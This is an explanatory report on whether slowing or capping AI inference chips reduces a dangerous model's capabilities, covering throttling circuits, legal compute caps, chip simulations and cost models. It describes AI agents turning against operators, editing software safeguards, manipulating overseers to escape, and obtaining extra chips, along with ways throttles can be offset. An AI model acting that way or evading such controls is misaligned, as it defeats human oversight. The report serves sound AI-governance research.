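# Does slower inference hardware reduce a model's dangerous capabilities or only its speed?

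## What slowing the hardware could mean, and what counts as a capability

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce outputs, such as answers, computer code or commands to another program. Some researchers have proposed slowing the specialised chips that do most of this work, or capping their speed, as a safeguard against models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons, or that might act against the people running them. How much protection this would give depends on whether slower chips reduce what a dangerous model can do or only make it take longer.

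### How a model produces an answer

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mainly of weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that a developer adjusts during training until the model's outputs score well. Running the trained model, called inference, uses these weights without changing them. The model processes text as tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one.

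A model answers a prompt in two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. It applies each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens together, so the arithmetic units are the bottleneck. In decoding, the chip produces the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. It fetches the weights again for every new token and does little arithmetic with them, so its speed depends mostly on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its arithmetic units.

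Speed has two measures. Latency is the time until one result arrives, such as the next token. Throughput is the total output per second across everything running at once. A chip that serves 128 conversations at 20 tokens a second each has a throughput of 2,560 tokens a second and a latency of a twentieth of a second per token. Adding a second identical chip to serve another 128 conversations doubles the throughput but leaves the latency unchanged.

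A slower chip does the same arithmetic on the same weights, so it produces the same text, apart from differences caused by rounding and the random choice among likely next tokens. The slowdown factor is how many times longer the same computation takes. At a factor of five, an answer that took 20 seconds takes 100.

### Three proposals for slowing the chips

The most detailed engineering proposal is to throttle a chip while it runs. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, designed small circuits that shrink the fast on-chip memory of a graphics processor (GPU), ration its bandwidth or delay its memory requests. The circuits are meant to guard against an AI agent that turns against its operator. Such an agent may have broad permissions on the computer it runs on, and it might edit the software safeguards stored there. It could not change a circuit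 that has no software interface, provided that nobody can tamper with the chip.

Ma and Forzani also wanted something milder than an off-switch. An operator who only suspects a model of misbehaving may not want to halt every other job on the chip, and a throttle can be adjusted by degrees. In simulation, cutting a single resource to an eighth lowered performance by up to 80%, a fivefold slowdown. Some other system has to detect the misbehaviour and signal the throttle, a problem they leave to others.

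Other limits are built into chips before sale or restrict who may buy them. US export controls already restrict sales of advanced chips to certain countries. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe two built-in limits: chips that cannot connect to more than a set number of others, and chips that run only with a valid cryptographic licence. They favour controlling hardware because chips are physical objects that a handful of companies make, whereas people can copy data and algorithms freely. A cap on connections can also limit speed, since developers spread large models over many chips that must constantly exchange data.

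Much of this has only been proposed. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms for feasibility and placed on-chip meters, which would count a chip's operations, among those that still need research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that they would take another 4 years to spread widely enough. Ma and Forzani object that, under fixed limits, a chip too weak to run a dangerous model is also too weak to run a useful one of the same size.

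The physicist Anthony Aguirre would put the limit into law. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes that governments cap the rate of computation behind any AI system's outputs, starting at 10²⁰ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation is a single addition or multiplication. The appendix *Compute accounting technical details* gives his definition of the rate:

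inference compute rate = operations used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

For one model running steadily, this is roughly the total speed of the cluster that runs it. Developers would have to start reporting at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which Aguirre equates with about 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By the same conversion, the cap is about 100,000 H100s working for one system. Exceeding the cap would be illegal until an international agreement lifted it.

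Aguirre's main reason is practical. Regulators can measure and verify computation, which they cannot easily do with capability, though he concedes that computation is a very imperfect proxy for capability and risk. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023), an earlier version of the essay, gives a second reason, which is that people cannot meaningfully supervise a system that runs dramatically faster than they do.

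How tight the cap is depends heavily on how the model works. Aguirre estimates that 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s was enough for a model like the original GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 system, to process text as fast as a person. That model needed about 560 trillion operations per token, and he takes seven tokens a second as the pace of human thought. The cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would let such a model run at least 10,000 times faster than that. The cap is much tighter for models that reason at length before answering. In the 2025 revision of the essay, Aguirre estimates that OpenAI's o3 spent 10²¹ to 10²² operations on each puzzle of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. A competent person needs perhaps 10 to 100 seconds per puzzle, so with the software of early 2025, matching that pace would take around 10²⁰ FLOP/s, the full cap. Better algorithms would change these figures, and Aguirre accepts that they could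 in time make the limit too high or irrelevant.

### Two meanings of capability

Part of the disagreement over slower chips is about a word. Ma and Forzani define capability as a function of a model's quality and its throughput, and at one point call it proportional to both. On the simplest reading,

capability ∝ output quality × tokens per second

and a fivefold slowdown cuts capability to a fifth. No experiment could show otherwise, because the result is built into the definition. As a measure of bulk work this is sensible enough: a system that writes fraudulent emails at a fifth of the speed does a fifth of the damage per day. It fits a single hard task badly. A model that can find a particular flaw in a program can still find it at a fifth of the speed, and one flaw may be all that an attacker needs.

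People who test models tend to define capability differently. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, treats capability as a curve showing how success changes with test-time compute, the computation a model uses on a task after training. Its researchers give an agent a small token budget, which limits how many tokens it may use, then a larger one, and record how often it succeeds at each. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the score is only a lower bound. The agent can use the tokens serially, in one long attempt where it explores and corrects its mistakes, or in parallel, across several shorter attempts, one of which may succeed.

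The horizontal axis of such a curve measures tokens, not seconds, so a slower chip does not change the curve.

Someone who follows Ma and Forzani and someone who follows AISI could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether a throttle lowers capability. It helps to split the term. *Capability without a time limit* is what a model can achieve when it may run for as long as it likes. *Capability within a time limit* is what it can achieve before a stated deadline on stated hardware. A simple identity connects them:

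tokens available = tokens per second × seconds allowed

S(N) is a model's success rate on a task when it can generate N tokens. If the model generates r tokens per second and has a deadline of t seconds, its success rate is S(r × t). Slowing it by a factor of s changes this to S(r × t ÷ s). A fivefold slowdown therefore has the same effect on the success rate as leaving the chip alone and cutting the deadline to a fifth.

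Suppose an agent generates 100 tokens a second and needs 3.6 million tokens to complete a task. At full speed it finishes in 10 hours; slowed fivefold, it needs 50. The slowed agent would still meet a deadline a week away, but with only a day it would run out of time with less than half of the work done. More generally, a fivefold slowdown doesn't reduce the chance of success if the success curve S is flat between a fifth of the available time t and all of it, but can reduce it greatly if the curve is steep there. The size of the reduction therefore depends on the shape of S and on t, which are not properties of the chip.

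The identity leaves out waiting time and the use of parallel copies. Agents spend part of their time waiting for a program to compile, a website to respond or a person to reply, and a throttled chip does not lengthen those waits. If half of the 10 hours is waiting, a fivefold slowdown stretches the job to 30 hours rather than 50. Operators can also run several copies of a model at once, which multiplies the tokens available per second. But tokens spread over ten separate attempts cannot always replace the same number in one long attempt, because some work is serial, meaning that its steps must follow one another. Extra machines help only with parallel work, whose steps can happen at the same time.

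### Speed and quality of mind

The distinction between thinking faster and thinking better is older than language models. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) called a human-equivalent mind with its clock speed turned up "weak superhumanity", and something beyond that "strong superhumanity". He imagined speeding up a dog's mind enormously and asked whether a thousand years of such "doggy living" would ever amount to one human insight, clearly expecting the answer to be no. In an aside, he also considered a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain. He thought it far-fetched that anyone would build one, but he described it as an artificial being that was "literally slow" and did not suggest it would be stupid.

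Vinge thought speed alone could be dangerous. In the same passage, he asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over what felt like years, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to release. The prisoner is no cleverer than the jailers, but escapes by having more time to think between their actions.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar division in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does but faster, and a quality superintelligence as one that manages intellectual tasks humans in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom also described a collective superintelligence, made of many smaller minds, which is good at work that can be divided into parts. In the guide's example of looking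 up a fact on the internet, one person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one person would.

These categories are not fully separate. Bostrom held that each form of superintelligence could eventually bring about the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can eventually achieve. Quality is also defined partly by speed. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Quality superintelligence*, by Pablo and Leo, a quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind, so a system slowed below that speed by its hardware would no longer qualify, even if its ideas were just as good.

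Speed and capability are even harder to separate in models that reason in text. Given more tokens, these models often solve problems they would otherwise fail, as AISI found on tasks in software, mathematics and cybersecurity. Under a deadline, a faster chip lets the model generate more tokens, so the user gets a better answer, not just an earlier one. But on problems where more tokens no longer improve a model's performance, extra time doesn't help, as with Vinge's dog, and a modest slowdown doesn't make its answers worse.

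### What can happen to a slowed model

Ma and Forzani expect a throttled AI either to deliver output of the same quality much later or to keep up its pace by switching to a weaker model. They don't account for deadlines, which can make a late result useless.

If a throttled model reaches the same result later, its capability without a time limit is unchanged. The throttle has only added a delay, four extra days on a job that would have taken one. Ma and Forzani value this delay as time for investigation, but it can help only if someone is investigating, because a model working unnoticed on a slow chip still reaches the same result.

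When a task has a deadline, slower hardware can make a model fail by finishing too late. A software company may patch the flaw that an attacker was working on, or an opponent may move first. The model's capability within that time limit then falls, perhaps to zero, even though the same model would have succeeded on a faster chip. Showing that this applies to a real danger requires knowing how many tokens the task needs, how fast the slowed system produces them, and how long the opportunity stays open.

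An operator can also win back speed by switching to a smaller, weaker model, which runs faster on the same throttled chip because it has fewer weights to fetch for each token. Of the three outcomes, only this one lowers what the system in use could achieve with unlimited time. Ma and Forzani count this "forced reduction in capability" as the intended effect, but "forced" is too strong. The stronger model's weights still exist, and an operator with no deadline can keep running them slowly if the result is worth the cost of the longer run.

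## Chip simulations: how much slower a model runs when cache and bandwidth are cut

Ma and Forzani's throttling circuits exist only as designs, so the researchers tested them in Accel-Sim, a program that simulates a graphics processor one clock cycle at a time. The fivefold slowdown comes from this simulation, which they configured as an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that is still commonly used for inference.

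### The simulated chip and the cuts

Ma and Forzani simulated individual kernels rather than whole language models, because simulating every clock cycle is slow. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip. They concentrated on the matrix multiplications that make up most of inference, using matrix sizes from three openly available models, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B. On a real A100, the models' matrix kernels fell into two groups, one for prefill and one for decoding, and Ma and Forzani chose one kernel from each for close study. The prefill kernel processes 4,096 prompt tokens together, and the decoding kernel processes one new token for each of 128 conversations.

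Data passes through several stores on its way to the arithmetic units. DRAM, the chip's main memory, holds the weights. The L2 cache, 40 MB on an A100, keeps copies of recently used data that all of the processor's cores can reach. Each core has shared memory, a small and very fast store for the data it is working on. A network called the interconnect carries data between the L2 cache and the cores.

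Ma and Forzani cut these resources step by step to an eighth of their normal size or speed. For delays, they went up to eight times the normal value. They define performance as one divided by running time, so

slowdown factor = 1 ÷ (1 − share of performance lost)

An 80% loss therefore means a slowdown factor of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5. The table lists the losses at the deepest cut, with the slowdown factor in brackets.

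| Resource | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| L2 capacity | 80% (5.0) | 3% (1.03) |
| L2 latency, raised eightfold | 3% (1.03) | 80% (5.0) |
| L2 bandwidth | 66% (2.9) | 19% (1.2) |
| Shared memory bandwidth | 63% (2.7) | 17% (1.2) |
| DRAM bandwidth | 34% (1.5) | 51% (2.0) |

The L2 capacity figure comes from reducing the cache's associativity, the number of slots where it can place a given piece of data. The A100 has 16 such slots, and the largest cut removes 14 of them.

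Ma and Forzani designed circuits for the throttles in the first four rows. They left out DRAM, where cuts strain the rest of the chip more, and slower clocks. Running the interconnect's clock at an eighth of its speed cut prefill performance by 87%, a 7.7-fold slowdown and the largest single effect they found, but a slow clock slows nearly every program on the chip. The largest slowdown from the four throttles they developed was fivefold.

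### Why prefill and decoding respond so differently

The two phases differ in how much arithmetic the chip does for each byte it fetches. A weight stored in 16 bits occupies two bytes, and the chip performs one multiplication and one addition with it for every token. If M tokens go through together, then

operations per byte fetched ≈ 2M ÷ 2 = M

*Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators* (Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel, 2026) lists the A100 as able to perform 312 trillion operations a second and fetch 1.6 trillion bytes a second from DRAM. The chip therefore needs about 195 operations per byte fetched to keep its arithmetic units busy. The decoding kernel (M = 128) has fewer operations per byte than that, so the arithmetic units are idle part of the time. The prefill kernel (M = 4,096) has about twenty times as many operations per byte as the chip needs.

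In prefill, many cores reuse the same blocks of data, and the L2 cache holds those blocks so the cores don't have to fetch them from DRAM each time. If the cache is too small, the chip discards data that the cores still need and has to fetch it again. A longer delay on each memory request hardly slows prefill, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait.

Decoding uses each weight once per step. Before the chip needs that weight again for the next token, it reads gigabytes of other weights, far more than a 40 MB cache can hold, so shrinking the cache barely slows decoding. But extra memory latency adds directly to the running time, because the cores have little other work to do while they wait for data.

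Measurements on real chips support this account. In *GreenLLM*, Liu, Zapater and colleagues (2025) ran a 14-billion-parameter model on A100s at core clocks from 210 to 1,410 megahertz. Towards the top of that range, prefill kept getting faster while decoding speed levelled off. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes the same pattern on the newer H200, where a lower clock slows prefill but memory limits the main decoding kernels at any clock speed.

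Limiting a chip's arithmetic is therefore a poor way to slow decoding. *A Hardware Evaluation Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (2023), an earlier simulation study from the same Princeton laboratory as Ma and Forzani's, compared the A100's processor with a version that had a quarter of its arithmetic capacity. The weaker chip took 3.25 times as long to prefill but only 0.1% longer to decode. The effect on decoding was larger in *SPAD* (2025), where halving the cores on a simulated H100, the A100's successor, slowed decoding by 22%.

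Memory bandwidth matters much more. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulation of a single chip running an 8-billion-parameter model, 10% more bandwidth cut decoding time by 8.8%, while 10% more arithmetic capacity had no effect. The gains shrink as bandwidth grows. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (Atmer, Yao and colleagues, 2025) found that quadrupling bandwidth raised the maximum decoding speed only about threefold.

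### How batch size moves the boundary

Operators can serve many conversations in one batch, so decoding does not always resemble Ma and Forzani's decoding kernel. To test the effect of batch size, Ma and Forzani varied M, the number of tokens in the batch, from 128 to 4,096 on a single matrix. The L2 delay worked best on small batches and the other three throttles worked best on large ones, with the changeover between 512 and 1,024 tokens. Servers often read some prompts while writing answers to others, and these mixed batches fall somewhere on the same curve of slowdown against batch size.

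Ma and Forzani did not go below 128, although an agent with a chip to itself decodes in a batch of one.

The L2 delay may also slow a model less on long texts. To attend to earlier text, a model reads the key-value cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. The delay slowed this attention step far less than the matrix multiplications. When Ma and Forzani added up the main kernels for each of the three models, attention was a small part of the decoding time, so the totals still followed the pattern in the table. But their simulated conversations averaged about 2,000 tokens. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in very long conversations, the cache can become larger than the model's weights, and the chip has to read it again for every new token. An agent deep into a long task would then spend more of its time on attention, and the L2 delay would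 probably slow it by less than a factor of five.

### A fivefold slowdown over a whole run

How much a fivefold slowdown in one phase lengthens the whole run depends on that phase's share of the run time. Usami and colleagues timed Llama2-7B, a small model from Meta, on an unthrottled A100. It read a 1,600-token prompt in about 0.1 seconds and wrote 1,600 more tokens in about 22 seconds. If the simulated losses carried over, shrinking the L2 cache would lengthen the reading to half a second and the whole job to about 23 seconds. Delaying the L2 cache would lengthen the whole job to about 110 seconds.

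Agents read far more than they write, since each new step adds to a growing history, but servers keep most of that history in the key-value cache and do not process it afresh. According to *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), decoding took 91.0–98.6% of the time agents spent running the model, and prefill only 1.4–9.0%. If p is the share for prefill and d the share for decoding,

slowdown of the run = p × prefill slowdown + d × decoding slowdown

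With these shares, the cut to L2 capacity would lengthen a typical agent's model time by only 9–39%, despite the 80% loss in prefill. The L2 delay, whose headline figure is also 80%, would make it 4.6 to 4.9 times as long. The capacity cut would matter mainly for work that is nearly all reading, such as sorting a large collection of documents with a one-word answer for each. An operator who wants to be sure of slowing both kinds of work has to apply both throttles.

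### Combining cuts and sparing other programs

Ma and Forzani also tested pairs of cuts, each just deep enough to halve performance on its own. If two cuts acted independently, a pair would leave a quarter of the original speed. Most pairs left more than that, because once a shortage of one resource limits speed, cutting another slows the model only a little more.

A few pairs of restrictions reduced performance further. In prefill, a smaller L2 cache sends more requests to DRAM, so slowing DRAM at the same time has a larger effect. In decoding, the effects of narrowing DRAM's data path and slowing its clock also compounded. Combinations could therefore slow a model more than fivefold, though some of them rely on the DRAM and clock controls that Ma and Forzani chose not to develop.

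The throttles take effect quickly. After a cut to shared memory, prefill settled at its new speed within about 5,000 clock cycles. Speed took longest to settle after a cut to L2 capacity, about 80,000 cycles, because data in the closed slots stays usable until the chip replaces it. At the A100's clock speed, 80,000 cycles is 57 microseconds, while Llama2-7B needed about 12 milliseconds per token in Usami and colleagues' tests. Each circuit needs at most about 10,000 flip-flops (one-bit stores), a negligible addition to a chip of this size.

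A throttle is more useful if it doesn't slow other programs on the chip much. Ma and Forzani tested six programs unrelated to language models, covering scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. The three L2 throttles slowed all six far less than the targeted kernel. The shared memory throttle spared all but one, a physics calculation that relies on shared memory. But switching off cores slowed nearly every program.

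Six sample programs are weak support for a general claim, and other simulations suggest exceptions. *Architecting the Next Generation of Asynchronous, Distributed GPUs for the AI Era* (Pan, An and colleagues, 2026) compared the H100, whose L2 cache has two halves that hold duplicate copies of some data, with a hypothetical H100 that had a single undivided cache with more usable space. A program that searches large graphs took 24% longer on the divided cache, and part of an image-recognition network also ran noticeably slower. A deliberate cut to L2 capacity would presumably slow those programs too.

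The L2 throttles also cannot target a single language model, because they act on the whole cache. A harmless chatbot on the same chip would slow down along with the suspect agent. The shared memory throttle is more flexible because it can act on some cores without affecting the rest.

### How far the simulation matches real chips

Accel-Sim's predictions of running time can be inaccurate. *Uncovering the Memory Hierarchy of Modern NVIDIA GPUs for Accurate Simulation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared an extended version of it with real hardware and found average errors of 32.5% for the A800, which belongs to the same generation as the A100, and 37.7% for the H100. *Analyzing Modern NVIDIA GPU cores* (2025) found errors of 100% or more on 10 of 143 test programs, with a worst case of 543%.

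The slowdown factor is a ratio of two simulated running times, so an error in running time does not necessarily carry over to it. If both times are 30% too long, the ratio is still right. But Wang and colleagues traced much of the error to the simplified model of the caches, and Ma and Forzani were cutting the caches, so the error may well change with the depth of the cut. If the time before the cut were exact and the time after it were off by a third in either direction, a simulated slowdown of 5 could be anything from 3.3 to 6.7 on a real chip.

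The twofold slowdown from cutting DRAM bandwidth to one eighth looks too small for some real systems. A decoding kernel that had been using all the available bandwidth would have slowed eightfold, so this one can have used no more than about a quarter of it before the cut. Some real software uses a similarly small share. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured single conversations on A100s and found that fetching the data at full bandwidth would account for only 19–42% of the time per token.

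Usami and colleagues' faster setup left less memory bandwidth unused. Fetching Llama2-7B's roughly 13.5 GB of weights takes 8.4 milliseconds at 1.6 trillion bytes a second, and the A100 produced a token in as little as 11.9 milliseconds. At an eighth of that bandwidth, the fetch alone would take 67 milliseconds, so decoding would be at least 5.7 times slower. The DRAM cut could therefore slow decoding on a well-tuned server more than any of the four throttles did in simulation.

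Cutting L2 capacity may slow a model less than Ma and Forzani's simulations suggest. The 2023 Princeton study found that enlarging the corresponding cache from 10 to 40 MB sped up prefill by only 11.8%, so a cut to a quarter would reduce performance by about 11%. Ma and Forzani's 80% loss came from a cut to one eighth, and they describe the loss as starting past a threshold, which may explain much of the difference. The Princeton simulator also recalculated the best way to divide the work on each chip, while Ma and Forzani kept the same kernels. They respond to the general objection that software could adapt to a cut by saying that their kernels already adjust to the hardware and have little left to gain.

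They simulated only one generation of chips. They expect the pattern to hold on later chips, which use the same kinds of memory, and think throttling may work even better as models come to depend more on memory. Pan and colleagues' results give some reason for doubt. On their simulated H100, the divided cache caused 20% more failed look-ups in the L2 cache during the attention step of prefill, yet the step took the same time. This loss of capacity is much milder than a cut to one eighth, so the result does not contradict the 80% figure, but it shows that the newer chip can absorb some extra failed look-ups without slowing down. The H100 also lets several cores share a single fetch from the L2 cache. Kernels that made full use of this gained little from extra L2 bandwidth, and a moderate cut might not slow them much either.

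Some chips, such as those made by Groq for inference, lack the cache and DRAM that these throttles act on, so slowing them would take a different kind of circuit. Usami and colleagues also tested a rack of 72 Groq cards, which keeps the whole model in fast memory on the chips themselves. The rack generated about 330 tokens a second, roughly four times as fast as the A100 handling a single conversation.

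### What running time says about risk

Ma and Forzani used a simulation to measure how long matrix multiplications take. No model in their study wrote text or attempted a task, so they have no success rates, with or without a deadline. The simulation gives the slowdown factor but none of the other quantities that determine whether a model meets a deadline.

Their claim that throttling lowers risk therefore rests on the argument that an operator must accept either later results or a weaker model. In support, they point out that US export controls and the European Union's AI Act already treat quantities of computing hardware as a stand-in for risk. The comparison is loose because the AI Act's threshold is based on the computation used to train a model, and throttling the hardware afterwards doesn't change that total or what the model learned.

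## Cost models: waiting, adding chips or running a smaller model

An operator whose chips slow down can wait longer for each answer, spread the model over more chips or switch to a smaller, weaker model. Cost models, which predict the speed and price of inference from a chip's specifications, help show which option an operator would choose. They also show that cutting a chip's memory bandwidth to a fifth often makes a large model much less than five times slower.

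### One chip and the size of the batch

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, built such a model at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It starts with a single chip and short texts. The chip can read the weights while it does the arithmetic, about two operations per weight for each conversation in the batch, so the slower of the two sets the pace:

reading time = bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth

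arithmetic time = 2 × number of weights × batch size ÷ operations per second

token latency = the larger of reading time and arithmetic time

An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. For a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights, each step takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.016 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each conversation. The chip can therefore serve about 300 conversations at once without delaying any of them, and each token then uses 1/300 of the chip time that it would in a batch of one. Above 300, arithmetic takes longer than reading, so each extra conversation slows all the others without reducing the chip time per token.

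If the bandwidth falls to a fifth, reading takes 24 milliseconds and every conversation runs at a fifth of its former speed. But the arithmetic units can then process about 1,500 conversations per step. An operator with that many users, and enough memory for their key-value caches, could keep the chip's throughput and cost per token unchanged. An operator with a single agent benefits from the larger batch only if the agent can make many attempts in parallel.

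### Spreading a model over more chips

Operators usually split a large model across several chips, so that each chip reads only part of the weights. Doubling the number of chips halves the reading time. But the chips must combine their partial results several times in every layer (one of the model's successive stages of processing), and this takes longer when more chips take part. Erdil's simplified model adds the two times together:

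token latency = 2a(√n − 1) + m ÷ n

Here n is the number of chips and m is the time a single chip would need to read all the weights. The network time a is the number of layers × the exchanges per layer × the time for data to hop from one chip to the next. The square root appears because the cost model assumes an arrangement of chips in which each exchange involves only about √n of them. The formula also assumes that the batch is small enough that reading the weights, not arithmetic, limits the speed.

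Adding chips shrinks the reading term and enlarges the network term, so some number of chips gives the lowest latency, whatever the budget. Setting the derivative to zero gives

best number of chips = (m ÷ a)^(2/3)

shortest token latency = 3a^(2/3)m^(1/3) − 2a

A model like Llama-3-70B has 70 billion weights and 80 layers, with four exchanges per layer. At 1 microsecond per hop, a is 0.32 milliseconds. One H100 takes 41.8 milliseconds to read the 140 billion bytes of 16-bit weights, so m is 41.8 milliseconds. Latency is lowest with about 26 chips, at 4.2 milliseconds per token, or 236 tokens a second. With a fifth of the bandwidth, m rises to 209 milliseconds, and the best speed is 130 tokens a second with about 75 chips. The model then runs 1.8 times slower and needs almost three times as many chips.

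The table applies these speeds to the earlier example of an agent that needs 3.6 million tokens, excluding time the agent spends waiting for other programs or people.

| Hardware | Chips | Tokens per second | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 26 | 236 | 4.2 hours |
| A fifth of the bandwidth, same chips | 26 | 93 | 10.7 hours |
| A fifth of the bandwidth, more chips | 75 | 130 | 7.7 hours |
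| Bandwidth and network both five times slower | 26 | 47 | 21 hours |

Even without extra chips, the bandwidth cut slows this system by only 2.5 times, because at full speed it spends about 62% of its time on exchanges between chips, which slower memory doesn't lengthen in the model. If one agent uses all the chips, the job costs about $220 at full speed and $1,160 on the 75 slower chips, at Erdil's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

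An operator who starts with few chips suffers nearly the full slowdown but can reverse it by adding more. Two H100s, the fewest with enough memory for this model, produce 47 tokens a second at full bandwidth and 9.5 at a fifth of it. Using 11 of the slower chips restores the speed to 47. By this calculation, adding chips can fully restore the speed of any system that ran below 130 tokens a second, but not of faster ones. Ordinary commercial services are probably in the recoverable range, since Erdil estimates that the most efficient way to sell this model's output is at about 69 tokens a second on eight H100s.

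This result assumes that the throttle does not slow the network between chips. If it slows exchanges between chips as much as it slows reading from memory, 26 chips is still the best number and the operator gets the full fivefold slowdown. The L2 delay that Ma and Forzani proposed might slow the exchanges too, because data from other chips passes through each chip's own memory system. They simulated one chip at a time and did not measure this.

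The other assumption is that the operator can get more chips. Sevilla (2026) estimated in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply, and export controls make chips even scarcer in China. A legal cap on how many chips can be connected to one another would also prevent the operator from adding chips beyond that limit. The case that most concerns Ma and Forzani is an operator throttling a suspect agent. That operator has no reason to add chips, so the agent would have to obtain them itself.

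### How well the simple model holds

The simplified model treats exchanges between chips as cheaper than they are. Erdil's full model adds a fixed delay of 6.8 microseconds to every exchange and about 4 microseconds to start each operation on the chip. It also limits the network's bandwidth and makes exchanges between servers slower than those within a server. For Llama-3-70B with 8-bit weights, it predicts these top speeds on three generations of Nvidia chips:

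| Chip | Tokens per second | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 152 | 24 |
| A100 | 132 | 32 |
| V100 | 105 | 102 |

The A100 has about half the H100's bandwidth, but its top speed is only 13% lower. The V100, a chip from 2017, is only 31% slower than the H100, although the operator needs four times as many chips. Erdil's rule of thumb is that doubling memory bandwidth shortens token latency by 20% or less when texts are short.

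Groq's chips offer some real-world evidence for this. They can read up to 80 trillion bytes a second, about 24 times as much as an H100. Yet in 2024 price and speed listings, Groq's service was generally only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips.

Newer comparisons also suggest that the connections between chips affect performance. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and interconnect as well as arithmetic. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), Li estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has about 25 times the H100's capacity for running agents, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times as fast. Linking these processors in groups of 72 instead of eight gives each one about 1.9 times the capacity. These figures measure total output, not the latency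 of one agent, so they support Erdil's point about the network only indirectly.

Memory bandwidth matters more when texts are long. Conversations in a batch share each read of the model's weights, but each conversation has its own key-value cache, which must be read separately. Mistral Large 2, a model with 123 billion weights, stores about 360 kilobytes of cache per token. With 100,000 tokens of history, it has to read 36 gigabytes of cache for each new token. On H100s at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs about $6 per million new tokens, and at a fifth of the bandwidth it would cost about $30. A bandwidth cut would therefore raise the cost of running an agent with a long history by more than the 70-billion-parameter example suggests.

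Some newer designs read much less cached data from memory. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 kilobytes per token but does more arithmetic as a result. Erdil finds that in models of this kind, arithmetic can become the bottleneck at around 10,000 tokens of history, and slower memory would then matter less.

### Trading users for speed

On real systems, giving each user faster answers greatly reduces total throughput. MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf speed tests, now varies the number of simultaneous requests and plots total output against the speed each user gets. Nexithon Technologies quotes two results for a rack of 72 Nvidia Vera Rubin processors. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens a second, or 31.9 per user. With five requests, each user got 160.9 tokens a second, but the total fell to 804. Giving each user five times the speed cut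 total output by a factor of about 61.

If everything in that system ran five times slower, it could still give five users about 32 tokens a second each, the speed it previously gave 1,536 users. A public service could hardly survive that loss of capacity, but someone could still run five agents at the ordinary speed.

Milder speed requirements reduce throughput less. StorageReview reported that four racks of GB300s running DeepSeek-R1 produced 2.49 million tokens a second when they could answer requests in any order and at any pace, and 38% fewer when they had to respond to users within set times.

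AgentPerf, a test from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions of coding agents and counts how many a system can run at once while keeping each above a minimum speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip. The H200 still met the minimum speed, but ran only about 1/41 as many agents per chip. This lower capacity limits bulk harms such as mass fraud far more than a task that needs only one agent.

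### Speeding up the same model

Operators can also recover some speed without adding chips or using a weaker model. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so reading the large model's weights once can yield several tokens. The large model rejects guesses by a rule that leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Erdil estimates that if the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, the most efficient speed for Llama-3.1-405B rises from 35 to 71 tokens a second. An operator who had not already used the technique could therefore offset a twofold slowdown, but many commercial services already use it and would not get this gain.

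Another method is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Halving the bits shortens token latency by around 20%, or more if the model then fits on a single chip or server. Rounding the weights this way can reduce output quality.

### How much speed a smaller model wins back

On a single chip serving one user, a model with a fifth of the weights runs about five times as fast. If bandwidth were cut to a fifth, a 14-billion-parameter model would therefore run about as fast as a 70-billion-parameter model did before the cut.

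Shrinking a model helps less when the operator spreads it over the number of chips that makes it fastest. Erdil finds that the top speed of a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token, is then inversely proportional to the square root of its size. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well, with shortest latencies of 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds for 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. After the bandwidth cut in the example above, an operator would have to shrink the model from 70 billion parameters to about 21 billion to raise its speed from 130 back to 236 tokens a second.

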